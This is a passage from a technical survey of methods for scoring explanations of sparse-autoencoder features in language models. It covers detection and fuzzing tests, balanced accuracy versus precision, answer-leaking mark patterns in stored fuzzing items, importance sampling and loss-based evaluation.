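Averaging a score over several samples of text makes it more repeatable, but doesn't reveal an explanation's false alarms if every sample leaves out the passages that would cause them. Researchers have proposed other tasks, texts and measures, but most solve only part of the problem.

### Yes-or-no answers

In detection and fuzzing, a language model called the scorer gives yes-or-no answers. It judges whole passages in detection and marked tokens in fuzzing.

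In 2024, EleutherAI used 70 test items per feature for each task:

| Task | Items with the answer "yes" | Items with the answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50 activating passages | 20 random passages on which the feature is silent |
| Fuzzing | 50 activating passages with the active tokens marked | 20 activating passages with randomly chosen silent tokens marked |

The activating passages came in equal numbers from each tenth of the feature's activation distribution. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages of 32 tokens each.

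A test that counts a passage from the weakest tenth of activations as much as one from the strongest removes one fault of the correlation coefficient. Using such a test, Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written only from the strongest examples were better at rejecting passages where the feature doesn't fire, but missed more of those where it fires weakly.

The usual measure is balanced accuracy:

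$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of "yes" items answered yes} + \text{share of "no" items answered no}\right)$$

A scorer that outputs "yes" for all 70 items has an accuracy of 0.71 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. Adding more non-activating passages doesn't change the expected balanced accuracy, because the formula computes the share of correct answers separately for each group. Researchers can therefore use as many activating passages as they like without inflating the score.

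Precision, however, depends on the mix of activating and silent passages, so balanced accuracy can be high when precision in ordinary text is low. The broad explanation from the density calculations covers every firing but also causes a false alarm on one silent token in a thousand. If the feature fires on one token in ten thousand, about 0.32 percent of 32-token passages contain a firing, and about 3 percent of the silent passages contain a false alarm. A scorer that follows the explanation perfectly has a balanced accuracy of 0.98, but in ordinary text only about one in eleven of the passages it accepts would activate the feature.

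A larger test would help. A scorer that correctly rejects 100 random silent passages could still, at 95 percent confidence, have a false-alarm rate of 3 percent and a precision of about 0.10. Showing that the precision is at least 0.5 would take about 940 silent passages without a false alarm. A test of that size is affordable with detection. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection on 100 passages for each of 100,000 features would cost $588 with Llama 70B, compared with $3,600 for all-at-once simulation. At the detection price, 940 passages per feature would cost about $5,500.

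Fuzzing can also give a high score to an explanation that is too broad. If a feature activates on "stop" only in some contexts but the explanation is just "stop", a scorer accepts a marked "stop" and rejects a marked "we" or "here". It therefore answers EleutherAI's items correctly unless a mark falls on a "stop" where the feature is inactive. Paulo and colleagues note that explanations that name the right token but not its context can score high on fuzzing and lower on detection.

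A low fuzzing score may result from the scorer's mistakes. When EleutherAI inspected individual features, the scorer often failed to recognise wrong marks, even though they were on random tokens. The researchers suspect the task was too hard for the model.

The scorer's threshold for answering "yes" also affects the score. On 50 features, Chen had Jev give a probability for each fuzzing item and counted anything above 0.5 as "yes". The balanced accuracy was 0.797, but the area under the ROC curve was 0.949. Jev usually gave correctly marked items higher probabilities than incorrectly marked ones, so much of the error came from the threshold. The area under the curve doesn't require a threshold and, like balanced accuracy, doesn't depend on the mix of items.

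### Agreement with simulation and with people

In EleutherAI's 2024 experiments, the average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score. When Paulo and colleagues scored the same 800 explanations in several ways, detection agreed with simulation less than fuzzing did, and so did two other methods that judge whole passages:

- In embedding scoring, a small model converts the explanation and each passage into vectors. The score measures whether the activating passages are closer to the explanation than the silent ones are.
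- In surprisal scoring, a language model computes how much more probable a passage becomes when the explanation comes before it. This gain should be larger for activating passages.

Agreement with simulation scores is only a rough check on a scoring method. EleutherAI doesn't treat simulation as ground truth, and a method that fixes simulation's faults should sometimes score explanations differently.

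Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fit particular passages, on a four-point scale. The ratings had these rank correlations with the automated scores:

| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

Fuzzing did best, but with 81 explanations its lead over simulation could be due to chance. The top rating was for an explanation that describes the activation of the tokens, a criterion that makes sense mainly for passages where the feature fires. The ratings are therefore probably a poor measure of false alarms in other passages.

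### Marks that give away the answer

A scorer can also get fuzzing items right without using the explanation, if correct and incorrect marks follow different patterns. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small. In these runs, unlike in EleutherAI's original version, the items whose correct answer is "no" are passages where the feature doesn't activate, with some tokens marked.

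The activating passages are the 17-token windows with the strongest activation usually in the centre. The code marks every token whose activation is at least 30 percent of the passage's maximum, so the centre token almost always has a mark. For the silent passages, the code resets its random number generator each time, which puts the marks in the same positions in every passage of a run, almost never in the centre. It also uses more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 in the activating passages. Two simple rules exploit these differences:

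| Predictor | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Yes" if the centre token has a mark | 0.979 |
| "Yes" unless the number of marks is the one used for silent passages | 0.969 |
| The language-model scorers | 0.838 |

Neuronpedia didn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code, and he had to infer which version had produced the runs. If the marks in silent passages were instead at random positions, the centre rule would score 0.880 and beat the scorers in only 523 of the 1,001 runs. The rule that counts marks is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on their positions.

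Other runs have the same problem. In Neuronpedia's newer runs for a Gemma model, the peak can be anywhere and the centre rule scores only 0.552, but counting marks still scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the scorers. These figures cover just 27 runs on 12 features. The current version of delphi always marks the 25th of 32 tokens in a silent passage, while only 4.3 percent of activating passages have a mark there, so answering "yes" unless that token is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.978. Chen also found that 10 of delphi's 50 activating test passages for each feature had already been shown to the explainer, which gives an advantage to explanations copied from those passages.

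This doesn't prove that the language models used the cues. For each of three scorers, Chen found 16 items on which the centre rule gives the wrong answer. Eleven of these were correctly marked but had no central mark, and the scorers accepted nine or ten of them. The other five were incorrectly marked and had a central mark, and the scorers rejected them all. This suggests that the scorers didn't rely on the centre, although 16 items are too few to be sure. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks, because they tended to do better on the features where the counting rule did better.

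#### Matching the marks

Chen gives an upper limit for any rule that uses only the marks. Let $P_+(m)$ be the share of "yes" items with the mark pattern $m$, and $P_-(m)$ the share of "no" items with it. Then

$$\text{BA} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \text{TV}), \qquad \text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_m |P_+(m) - P_-(m)|$$

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose 60 percent of the "yes" items have one mark, 30 percent have two and 10 percent have four, while every "no" item has four. The distance is ½(0.6 + 0.3 + 0.9) = 0.9, so the limit is 0.95. The rule "yes unless there are four marks" reaches this limit because it accepts 90 percent of the "yes" items and rejects every "no" item.

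A possible repair based on the formula is to give each silent passage the mark positions of a randomly chosen activating passage of the same feature and length. Mark positions then have the same distribution in silent and activating passages, so every rule based only on marks has an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5. Chen derived this construction but did not build or test items that use it.

Matched marks would still leave cues in the text. A copied mark might fall on "the", and a scorer could reject it just because features seldom fire on "the". Scoring with a shuffled explanation would reveal this shortcut. Matched marks also don't ensure that precision is tested, because the explanation "stop" would still pass unless the copied marks fell on a "stop" where the feature was inactive.

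### Silent passages that resemble active ones

One way to test precision with few passages is to choose silent passages that match an overly broad explanation. EleutherAI looked for these using features similar to the one being explained. Each feature of a sparse autoencoder has a decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. If two features have similar directions, passages that activate one may be good counterexamples for the other. Such pairs are common in large dictionaries, where several specific features often replace one broad feature.

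For the unit that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", a neighbour might fire on "bus stop". The table compares detection with random silent passages and with silent passages that all contain "stop". It uses the precision and recall figures from the earlier example and assumes that none of the random passages contains "stop":

| Explanation | Balanced accuracy, random passages | Balanced accuracy, passages with "stop" |
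|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The random passages cannot distinguish "stop" from the exact explanation. With the harder passages, "stop" does no better than guessing.

Finding good counterexamples is difficult because similar features often fire on the same passages. A passage that activates a neighbouring feature counts as a counterexample only if the original feature does not fire on it. EleutherAI said its approach did not fully account for this overlap, and it left the results out of its main findings. The method also depends on which features the dictionary contains. If no other feature fires on "bus stop", the search may never find that mistake.

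EleutherAI suggests other ways to make counterexamples, for example by replacing the active token with a synonym that does not activate the feature, or by changing the surrounding words. The researchers also tried generation scoring, where a language model writes ten passages that fit the explanation and the researchers count how many activate the feature in the subject model. For a significant fraction of 300 explanations, the passages did not activate the feature. Like the tests by Huang and colleagues, this measures precision without searching ordinary text, but a language model given "stop" might write mostly "don't stop", and the passages would then not reveal the problem.

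Testing an explanation on difficult passages reveals mistakes but not how common they are in ordinary text. Suppose that a feature fires on 100 passages in a collection of a million, and that its explanation matches all of these and 30 percent of the difficult passages on which the feature doesn't fire. Its balanced accuracy on these two groups is 0.85. If the collection contains 1,000 difficult passages on which the feature doesn't fire, the explanation produces 300 false alarms and has a precision of 0.25. If it contains 100,000, the explanation produces 30,000 and has a precision of 0.003. To estimate precision in ordinary text, a researcher has to know how much of that text each test passage represents.

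### Sampling with known probabilities

Importance sampling draws informative inputs more often than others, then reduces their weight in proportion to the oversampling. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) applied it to image classifiers in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) is the revised version of that paper.

In these studies, people replace the simulator and judge whether an image contains the concept in an explanation. Earlier surveys usually showed them only the images that activated a neuron most strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall. Labelling all 50,000 images in a dataset would allow a proper correlation but would cost about $600 per explanation.

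#### The estimator

Suppose that there are $N$ inputs, so that uniform sampling would draw each one with probability $p(x) = 1/N$. A researcher instead draws $n$ inputs with probabilities $q(x)$ and gives each the weight

$$w_i = \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

An input that is ten times as likely to be drawn counts one tenth as much. The weighted correlation is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \cdot \frac{a_i - \hat{\mu}_a}{\hat{\sigma}_a} \cdot \frac{s_i - \hat{\mu}_s}{\hat{\sigma}_s}$$

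where $a_i$ is the true activation, $s_i$ is the prediction, and the means and standard deviations use the same weights.

The estimate varies least if each input's probability is proportional to the size of its contribution to the correlation. That contribution depends on the prediction, which isn't known until the test is run. *Beyond Top Activations* therefore estimates where the concept is present with SigLIP, an image-and-text model that takes little compute. It samples uniformly from the whole dataset 20 percent of the time and uses SigLIP's estimates to choose the remaining inputs. This keeps $q(x)$ at or above $0.2\,p(x)$, so no input can have a weight above 5.

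#### An example with a rare feature

Suppose a feature fires on 100 tokens in a million-token text. Its explanation is "stop", and the simulator predicts a firing on all 1,100 occurrences of the word, including 1,000 where the feature does not fire. The correlation between predicted and actual activations over the whole text is 0.30.

A researcher can afford to test 1,000 tokens. A word search finds the 1,100 occurrences of "stop", and the researcher draws 80 percent of the sample from these and 20 percent from the whole text. On average, the sample looks like this:

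| Kind of token | Number in the sample | Weight of each | Total weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop", feature fires | 73 | 0.00137 | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| "stop", feature silent | 727 | 0.00137 | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| Other tokens | 200 | 5 | 999 | 99.9% |

The feature fires on 7 percent of the sampled tokens, but the weights restore its natural density of 0.01 percent and the natural proportion of false alarms, and the weighted correlation is again 0.30. With this many false alarms in the sample, repeated samples would usually give correlations between 0.27 and 0.34. A uniform sample would need about 727,000 tokens to include as many occurrences of "stop", and one of only 1,000 tokens would contain no real firing nine times out of ten.

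The estimate becomes much less stable if the guide misses some of the predicted firings. Suppose that the simulator takes "stop" loosely and also predicts a firing on 1,000 occurrences of "halt", where the feature is silent. The correlation over the whole text is now 0.22. The word search doesn't find "halt", so it can enter the sample only through the 200 other tokens:

- In 82 percent of samples, it doesn't appear at all, and the estimate stays near 0.30.
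- In most of the remaining samples, it appears once. With a weight of 5, this single token stands for 5,000 false alarms in the full text, and the estimate falls to about 0.13.

The weights make the estimated number of false alarms correct on average, but not the estimated correlation, because it doesn't change in proportion to that number. In this example, the estimated correlation would average about 0.27, which is still too high. More uniform draws would reduce this bias but leave fewer draws for the tokens that the guide selects.

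#### What the image experiments found

*Beyond Top Activations* reports that guided sampling needed about 13 times fewer images than uniform sampling for the same accuracy. (The version from 2025 had put the saving at about 30 times.) The *Beyond Top Activations* supplement groups neurons by how well the guide recognised the concept, using the area under the ROC curve. With 180 images, the average error as a share of the true correlation was:

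| Guide's area under the curve | Uniform sampling | Guided sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 51% | 21% |
| Above 0.99 | 68% | 9% |

A good guide reduced the error more than sevenfold, while a poor one helped little but did no harm. Sampling images by activation, without a guide, also worked better than uniform sampling, but not as well as using SigLIP.

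The experiments did not include language models or sparse features. For text, drawing whole passages would be more practical than drawing single tokens, since a simulator needs the context and can rate all the tokens in a passage together. Each token would then have its passage's weight. A word search or the small model from embedding scoring could guide the sampling.

#### Errors by the raters

Restoring the natural density also gives full weight to the simulator's mistakes. If an explanation is exactly right but the simulator wrongly predicts a firing on one silent token in a thousand, the score for a feature that fires on one token in ten thousand is 0.30. An overly broad explanation can get the same score with a flawless simulator. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to check whether the false alarms follow from the explanation.

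Human raters cause the same problem. On the crowdsourcing platform used in *Beyond Top Activations*, about 23 percent of ratings were wrong, so most of the "yes" answers for a rare concept could be mistakes. The paper collects several ratings for each image and uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that the concept is present. If the concept is present in 5 percent of images and two of three raters say "yes", this probability is about 15 percent, although a majority vote would count the concept as present. If all three say "yes", it rises to 66 percent.

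The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Running the same simulator three times would help much less because it tends to repeat its mistakes, as Jev's nearly unchanged predictions across runs suggest. Several different language models might work better, but they could also make the same mistakes.

### Measuring the effect on the model's loss

Precision and recall count every firing equally, whether or not it affects the subject model's output. To account for this effect, Gao and colleagues propose replacing a feature dictionary's activations with values predicted from the explanations, using the autoencoder to turn these values back into an internal state, and running the rest of the subject model from that state. The score is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token.

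The predictions first need a suitable scale. Gao and colleagues multiply each prediction $s$ by

$$\lambda = \frac{E[sa]}{E[s^2]}$$

where $E$ is the average over a set of training tokens. This is the factor that minimises the average of $(a - \lambda s)^2$.

For an on-or-off feature, the effect of this scaling is easy to calculate. Let the activation be $A$ when the feature fires and let $s$ be 1 on each predicted firing. If the explanation has precision $P$ and recall $R$, then $\lambda = PA$, and the remaining squared error is

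$$E[(a - \lambda s)^2] = (1 - PR)\,E[a^2]$$

The explanation therefore recovers a share $PR$ of the squared activation. At a density of one in ten thousand, the broad explanation recovers about 9 percent, and the narrow one, with perfect precision and a recall of 0.5, recovers 50 percent. Precision and recall both affect the reconstruction, so a researcher doesn't have to choose how to weight them. Features that fire often or strongly also have more influence, since their $E[a^2]$ is larger.

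Replacing the whole dictionary at once can reveal false positives that seem negligible when each feature is tested separately. If each of 131,072 features had a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, an average token would have about 131 features wrongly predicted as active, compared with 32 that are actually active in one of the autoencoders of Gao and colleagues. The scaling would weaken the false and correct predictions by the same factor.

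So far, Gao and colleagues have tried this only on GPT-2 small, using token patterns from Neuron to Graph as the explanations. These explained more of the model's performance than a baseline that used only pairs of neighbouring tokens. The loss was lower for autoencoders with more features and for those with fewer features active at once.

English explanations would cost far more, because a simulator would have to predict every feature on every token. At Chen's projected price for Jev with two levels, simulating 131,072 features on 100,000 tokens would cost about $38,000. A large laboratory could afford this, but it is too expensive for routine comparisons.

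The loss also includes the autoencoder's own errors, so it will be high even with perfect explanations if the autoencoder reconstructs the model's state poorly. A fair test should therefore compare the loss from predicted activations with the loss from the real ones.

The choice of baseline also affects the score. Setting a model's internal state to zero damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. Gao and colleagues inserted an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 and found that it preserved 98.2 percent of the model's performance measured against this baseline, but the resulting loss was only as good as that of a language model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

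A low loss shows that the explanations predict the activations well enough for the model to work, but not that they describe each feature's effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues test explanations of that effect with intervention scoring. They artificially activate a feature while the subject model writes a text, then measure how much the text raises the probability that a second language model assigns to the explanation. One feature of Gemma 2 9B had a detection score of only 0.6, but activating it made the model write words associated with reputation. A feature with a low detection score can therefore have a clear effect on the output, even if the texts that activate it share no simple pattern.

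### What to report with a score

A published score is easier to judge alongside the results of simple alternatives. Chen recommends reporting the score of the best rule that doesn't use the explanations, tested on the same items, along with the shuffled-explanation control. He counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if it is higher than the rule's score and falls to the rule's level or below when the explanations are shuffled. Researchers should choose the rules before looking at the data, because the best of many rules will look good partly by chance.

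Neuronpedia's fuzzing scores fail this test because 0.838 is below the 0.969 from counting marks. The scorers may still have used the explanations, but we can't tell from these items. Detection avoids these cues because its passages have no marks. On a separate set of 50 features from the same autoencoder, Jev's balanced accuracy in detection was 0.803 with the right explanations and 0.504 with shuffled ones.

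For simulation, the within-text part of the score shows whether the simulator finds the right tokens. Detection and fuzzing have no such formula, but reporting both gives similar information. Detection tests whether the scorer finds the right passages, and fuzzing, in EleutherAI's original form, tests whether it finds the right tokens within them. Paulo and colleagues also recommend using more than one score because the methods fail in different ways.

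Scoring explanations on several independent draws of text shows whether the difference between them is larger than the noise. Chen had Jev score all 105 of Neuronpedia's explanations for 49 features, most of which had two. The best explanation differed between the stored snippets and the random-offset windows for 13 of the 49 features, or 27 percent. It differed about as often, 25 to 31 percent of the time, between two halves of the same set, so sampling noise alone could explain the difference between the sets. Ten windows per feature were too few to choose reliably even between two explanations.

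The counts behind a score are also useful. For example, if a paper reports a balanced accuracy of 1.00, a feature density of 0.01 percent, and a test that included 100 silent passages of 32 tokens each, a reader can work out that precision in ordinary text might still be as low as 0.10. For a weighted sample, the largest weights show how much the result depends on a few passages.

Even with all these numbers, researchers can't tell which of the possible causes led to a low score. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, make this criticism of most current evaluations and propose assessing features without writing explanations for them. This could help researchers compare dictionaries, but anyone who wants to use a particular explanation would still have to test it.
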